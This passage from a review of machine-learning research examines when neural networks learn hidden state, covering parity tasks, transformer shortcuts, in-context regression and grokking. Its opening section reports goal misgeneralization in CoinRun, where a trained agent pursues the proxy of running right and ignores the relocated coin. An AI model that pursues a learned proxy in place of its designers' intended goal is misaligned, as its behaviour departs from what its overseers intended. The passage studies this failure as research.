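In other tasks, an agent can earn its whole reward by following a cue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

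The training levels allowed this because going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so an agent would have gained nothing by representing the coin as its goal. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The part of the agent that estimates future reward relied on a different cue. It gave the highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there.

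The coin may have had a slight influence. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected 59.1% of randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.5%, but the study suggests that the trained agent survived longer and so ran into more coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

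CoinRun shows that reward does not always make an agent represent what its designers had in mind. It is weaker evidence about whether agents build maps, because the agent could still get through the level after the coin was moved. The agent failed only in how it responded to the coin, whose position had never mattered during training.

### When reward doesn't teach the hidden state

It is easier to measure how often agents succeed without learning a hidden state when researchers know the world's state exactly. Allchin (2026) built many small worlds of this kind in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. In one, the agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones. At each step, it has a 50% chance of getting to choose the next symbol, which is otherwise random. The agent earns a reward only if the finished sequence contains an even number of ones.

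An agent that chooses the last symbol and knows whether the count so far is odd or even always wins. If the last symbol is random, the agent wins half the time. The two cases are equally likely, so the best possible success rate is 75%. An agent that has lost count can do no better than 50%, or two-thirds of the best.

One training method never exceeded that two-thirds, even with five times as much training, and a probe found no trace of the count. A stronger method reached about 80% of the best rate and learned the count only partly. The network was capable of tracking the count, since it did so perfectly when Allchin trained it directly on that task. A likely reason for the failure is that one later random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, so the reward gives almost no information about whether an earlier choice was good.

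Allchin then trained agents on 153 randomly generated worlds. In 103 of them, as in the counting task, no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same one, so early events never stop mattering. The agents failed to learn the state in 86 of these worlds and in 20 of the other 50. Most of the agents that failed also earned little reward. Agents reached at least 85% of the best possible success rate in 28 worlds, and they had learned the state in 26 of those. High reward was therefore a good sign in these worlds that an agent had learned the state, but agents did not always learn the state when they needed it to do well.

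Agents could also learn the state and still act badly. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, a probe read the state well, but the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate.

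## How data, architecture and training decide which solution is learned

Allchin's agents had networks that could track whether a count was odd or even, but they learned to do so only partly or not at all when trained on reward alone. The theorems in earlier sections establish what an agent must retain to succeed. They don't determine what a network learns from limited examples, because several very different solutions may fit those examples equally well.

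### Why stored answers run out

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that any system that behaves intelligently must contain representations that reflect the structure of the world, because the alternative, a table of responses to every possible input, would be too large to fill. Poldrack's example is a greyscale photograph of a cat with about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels of grey. The number of possible images of that size has about 3.7 million digits. A system that had to learn the right response to each possible image separately would encounter almost none of them, and nothing it learned about one image would help with another, even the same photograph shifted by three pixels.

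To generalise, a network therefore needs a bias towards some ways of extending the data, and that bias has to match how the world is structured. Image-recognition networks apply the same small filters all over a picture, so what they learn about a cat's ear in one corner also works in the others. Poldrack attributes much of their success to this kind of match between their design and the structure of visible things.

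This is a good argument against tables but a weaker one for representations. The shared structure can be in a network's fixed wiring, as it is with the filters, and the output can still depend only on the current picture. Poldrack offers separate evidence that the states inside such networks should be called representations, such as their close resemblance to activity in a monkey's visual cortex. But these states recode what is in view and don't stand for anything absent. The fielder's rule for catching a ball covers every possible flight without a table or a prediction. Poldrack also concedes that some habits may come from learning that uses no knowledge of how situations relate to one another.

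The argument rules out storing a separate answer for each input in a rich world, but it doesn't determine whether a network learns a compact rule for responding or maintains a state. When the right answer depends on something hidden, the network has to use the history of its inputs. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the network has to treat many of them alike, or it will have no answer for those that weren't in its training data.

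### Running parity

The simplest task of this kind is running parity. A network reads a string of zeros and ones and, after each symbol, outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. One bit of memory is enough. It starts at "even", switches at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. For the string 0110, the outputs are even, odd, even, even. This two-state machine works for strings of any length.

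A network trained on every string of up to ten symbols could instead learn a separate internal state for each of the 2,046 strings. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the two-state machine gives an answer for longer strings. Changing any one symbol reverses the answer, so a network can't infer the answer for a new string from a similar stored one.

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on these strings, and it then gave correct answers for strings of 10,000 symbols. They mapped its internal states throughout training, treating two strings as one state if they produced almost identical activations. The network began with only a few states, which split until they formed a tree with a separate state for each string. States began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero.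 Once they formed a closed set, in which every further symbol led to a state already in the set, the error dropped for all lengths at once.

The merging happens because similar activations produce similar outputs. The count is odd after both 1011 and 0010, so the correct answers are the same for both histories whatever comes next. If the network already answers correctly after one of them, moving the other's activations closer also improves the other's answers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which can bring the two sets of activations together.

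In van Rossem and Saxe's simplified mathematical model, two nearby states merge if their histories call for the same output after every continuation in the training data and if

*C* < *N* · *G*^(*n* − *m*).

Here *N* is the number of those continuations, *n* is the length of the shortest one, *m* is the length of the shorter history, and *C* is a constant that depends on the network. The untrained network multiplies the distance between two activation patterns by *G* at each step, and *G* is below one when the initial weights are small. If *G* is 0.1, each extra symbol in the shorter history makes the right-hand side ten times larger. Merging therefore requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough histories.

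The experiments matched this well. All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on every possible future output. As the researchers added data or reduced the initial weights, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100%, even though the networks with chance accuracy had also fitted their training data. Tasks based on randomly generated machines with up to seven states gave similar results.

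The taxi study took the same requirement, that two histories agree on every continuation, from Myhill and Nerode. Wentworth's proof needed a penalty on memory before an agent would merge such histories, but these networks merged many, though not all, of them without any penalty. The final network behaved exactly like the two-state machine but had far more than two states. The theory models only two histories at a time and leaves out most of the rest of training, so it explains how a general solution can arise but doesn't guarantee that one will.

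Initial weights have a similar effect in many other networks. *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) reviews evidence that a network with large random initial weights can learn a task almost entirely by adjusting its output connections. Researchers call this "lazy" learning. With small initial weights, training reshapes the internal activations to suit the task, which they call "rich" learning. In a lazy recurrent network, the random connections can preserve traces of past inputs, so a probe might find a cue that training never taught the network to keep. This is one more reason to run the same probe on an untrained network.

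### Shortcuts in transformers

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can attend to the whole string, so it doesn't have to update a state at every symbol. It processes the string in a fixed number of layers.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can compute parity in a single layer. Attention averages the symbols, which gives the proportion of ones. The rest of the layer converts this to a count and computes whether the count is odd. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than the task has steps.

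Shortcuts exist for every machine with a finite number of states. Suppose someone rearranges a row of cups eight times. One layer can combine neighbouring moves into four double moves, a second can combine those into two, and a third into one. By the same method, a hundred moves take seven layers. The intermediate activations encode what a run of moves would do to any starting order, not the order of the cups at a given moment.

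Liu and colleagues prove that the number of layers can stay fixed as the input gets longer, for every machine built from counters that restart after a fixed number and memories that new inputs overwrite. These machines can't track five objects through arbitrary rearrangements. No transformer of reasonable size and fixed depth can do so for strings of every length, unless two classes of computational problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. Most theorists expect them to differ, but nobody has proved it.

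Training does find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to simulate 19 machines on strings of 100 symbols. For each machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind, though training was unstable and many runs did worse. The transformers trained on parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, failed on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of ones. A recurrent network made no mistakes on either. The transformers probably failed because they counted the ones and had to learn separately whether each count was odd or even. Fewer than one in a thousand random strings of 100 symbols contain more than 65 ones, so the transformers had little training on high counts.

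The same transformers could learn a solution that works at any length if they wrote out each intermediate state and attended mainly to recent symbols.

Shortcuts also take more data to learn. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found that as the number of states and the length of the string increase, the number of examples needed grows much faster for a transformer than for a recurrent network. Training a transformer on strings of one length hardly helped it on other lengths, and sometimes made it perform worse on them. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so an example of any length helps it learn the update that all lengths share.

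### Following shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which shortcut language models learn. They trained models on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Every successful model used one of two methods. The researchers had thought a model might simulate the rearrangements one at a time, but found no sign of this.

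Some models combined neighbouring moves into longer and longer runs, as in the example of the cups. Others first used their early layers to work out parity, which is whether a rearrangement is equivalent to an odd or even number of swaps. Parity rules out half the possible orders. If three objects start as ABC, an even number of swaps can lead only to ABC, BCA or CAB. These models then combined runs of moves to choose among the remaining orders.

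Probes and interventions gave consistent evidence about which models used which method. A linear probe could read parity from fairly early layers in models that started with parity, but only at the last layer or not at all in the others. The researchers also ran each model on two sequences that differed only in their first move, and copied the activations for a growing initial stretch of one sequence into the other. The stretch they had to copy to change the answer grew exponentially with layer depth, as expected if each layer doubles the length of the runs. In models that used parity, copying at intermediate layers could restore the rest of the answer but leave its parity wrong.

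Models that used parity and models that didn't were both accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy fell steeply. The models that used parity usually failed at shorter lengths than the others, but they still got the parity right on some sequences that were too long for them to get the full order right.

Which method a model learned depended heavily on chance, and changing only the order of the training examples could switch it. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually combined runs directly if they had already trained on ordinary text and started with parity if they hadn't. Training a model on parity first led it to use parity afterwards, even when it would otherwise have combined runs directly. Two networks with the same design, trained on the same examples, can therefore give the same answers in ordinary tests but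 compute them differently.

### Recurrence helps, but not always

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer that combines the two designs. Some of its layers process all the symbols in parallel, while others receive the final state from the previous symbol. On sequences of swaps eight times as long as those in training, the model gave the correct final order of five objects 97% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an ordinary transformer. When the state was passed on only once every four symbols, accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on the parity of 64 symbols stayed at 99%. Parity is easy to work out in batches because the order of the symbols doesn't matter.

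*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that the most popular form of recurrence cannot track some kinds of state, and that repeating a transformer's layers a fixed number of times only delays the point at which it runs out of depth. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), recurrence helped only when the operations were written in a suitable form, and even then accuracy approached chance on much longer sequences.

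Much also depends on what the task asks a network to update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into four levels, which correspond to lines of computer code:

- A variable gets a value once, as in x = 4.
- New values can replace old ones, so x = 4 may give way to x = 2.
- A variable can change by reference to itself, as in x = x + 5.
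- Variables can exchange values with one another.

At the first two levels, a network that can look back at earlier lines just has to find the latest one that sets x. At the third level it has to add up every change since that line, and at the fourth it has to follow a value from one variable to another. At these last two levels, altering an early line is much more likely to alter the final answer.

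The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent network, generalised perfectly on the first three levels and partly on the fourth. Transformers learned the first two levels well at the training lengths but became unreliable on longer sequences, and they didn't fully learn the fourth level even at the training lengths.

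One of these results conflicted with earlier theory. A recurrent network can track parity by storing a number and multiplying it by −1 each time it reads a 1. Researchers had proved, assuming exact arithmetic, that certain networks that never multiply their stored values by a negative number can't track parity. But such networks succeeded at the third level, which includes tasks of this kind. The 2026 study constructs a network that tracks parity because its numbers are rounded, so what a design can represent may depend on how the hardware rounds numbers.

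The study also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (word fragments). They may still keep a state on shorter inputs, since even a model that updated its state correctly 999 times in 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 updates without a mistake.

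### When training contains enough different tasks

The variety of the training data can matter more than the amount. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a problem that resembles working out a shop's prices from its customers' bills. Each task is a shop with its own prices for eight goods. The transformer sees up to 16 baskets with their totals, which contain small random errors, and has to predict the total for each basket from the ones before it. (In the experiment, prices and quantities were random numbers and could be negative.)

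The hidden fact is the price list, and there are two good ways to infer it. If the training data came from *M* shops, a transformer could store all *M* price lists, give each a weight according to how well it explains the totals so far, and average them. This is the best possible method for those shops. Or it could estimate the prices from the baskets alone, using a standard formula called ridge regression:

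*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*.

Here *ŵ* is the estimated price list, the rows of *X* are the baskets, *y* is the list of totals, *σ*² is the variance of the errors, and *I* is the identity matrix. This method does slightly worse on the training shops, but it works for any shop.

Transformers trained on up to about 64 shops behaved as if they had stored the price lists, and they did badly on new shops. Those trained on more shops came closer to the general method. The effect of further training reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 shops. More examples from the same shops pushed a transformer towards the stored lists below that threshold and towards the general method above it, even though the stored lists would have given a lower training error there. The threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 shops for 8, 16 and 32 goods, so it grew only in proportion to the number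 of goods, while the range of possible price lists grew exponentially.

It is less clear whether the general solution lasts. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for four times as long and found the same threshold, which they took as evidence that the general solution was not just a result of unfinished training. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorised one, so a network passes close to it on the way to memorising. The theory in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) also predicts that the general solution appears first and is later replaced, after a period that lengthens as the tasks become more varied.

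*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by using two thresholds instead of one. More varied data slows memorisation but hardly affects how quickly the general method forms, so above the lower threshold the general method appears first. Above the higher threshold, the general method stays, probably because the network lacks room to store all the tasks. This explanation fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging their smaller transformer raised its threshold.

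Variety affects how generally the network treats the hidden fact, but these results don't show that it makes a network maintain a running state, since the transformer could see all the baskets throughout. The taxi-route networks are a similar case, because the one trained on random walks learned a far more accurate street map than those trained on shortest paths.

### Grokking

In other tasks, memorisation comes first. Researchers often train small networks on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 7 = 4 on a twelve-hour clock, and test them on sums left out of training. In a typical case from *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network memorises its training examples within a few hundred steps. Its accuracy on new examples stays at chance for tens of thousands more steps, then jumps to 100%. Power and colleagues reported this pattern in 2022 and called it grokking.

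After the jump, networks trained on clock arithmetic contain a general procedure that represents numbers by regular cycles. A common explanation, which *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) summarises, is that a memorising circuit forms quickly, while a general one forms slowly but needs smaller weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then gradually shifts the network towards the general circuit. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that stronger penalties make the jump happen earlier. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay also lowered the number of tasks their transformers needed, but made their predictions worse.

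The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because grokking can also occur without it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes such a case and concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* treats the delay as a search for the right subspace, a limited set of directions in which the general solution lies. When the researchers calculated this subspace before training and started the network in it, changing nothing else, the median time to the jump fell from 64,050 steps to 150. In that experiment, at least, the delay came mostly from where the network started.

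The order differs from that in the shop task, perhaps because a small set of sums is quicker to memorise than tens of thousands of price lists. Like the subtraction problems in an earlier section, clock arithmetic can't show whether a network maintains a state. In running parity, the change from stored answers to a general procedure does produce a maintained state, since the recurrent network first built its tree of strings and then merged the branches.

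### Which conditions favour which solution

In the table, "proved" means that a theorem shows what a solution needs or can do. It doesn't mean that training will find it.

| Condition | What it favours | Status | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current input always settles the best action | Input tracking | Proved | Fully visible worlds with one fixed reward |
| The whole history stays in the input | Looking back, or combining moves in parallel | Proved possible and measured | Transformers on machines with few states |
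| Training covers few tasks, or only shortest routes | Stored answers or local rules | Measured | Shop prices and taxi routes |
| Initial weights are large or data is scarce | A separate state for each string | Measured | Recurrent networks on running parity |
| The network first trains on a partial answer | A method that starts from that answer | Measured | Rearranged objects |
| The text states the relevant facts outright | Searching the text when a question comes | Conjectured | Language models reading stories |
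| A hidden fact changes the best action and leaves no trace in view | Keeping some record of it | Proved | Agents with low regret |
| Past inputs reach the output only through the current state | Keeping everything that helps prediction | Proved | Recurrent networks that predict as well as possible |
| Memory is costly and later tasks vary | Keeping a belief state and nothing more | Proved | Agents that make the best possible decisions |
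| Data is plentiful and initial weights are small | Merged states that work at any length | Measured, with a simplified theory | Recurrent networks on machines with few states |
| Arbitrary rearrangements continue without limit | Recurrence, written-out steps or more layers | Proved if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | Transformers tracking five or more objects |
| Training covers many different tasks | A general procedure | Measured, though it may not last | Shop prices |
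| Training penalises large weights | A general procedure | Measured, cause disputed | Small arithmetic tasks |
| Training text contains many values that keep changing | A maintained state | Conjectured | Large language models |
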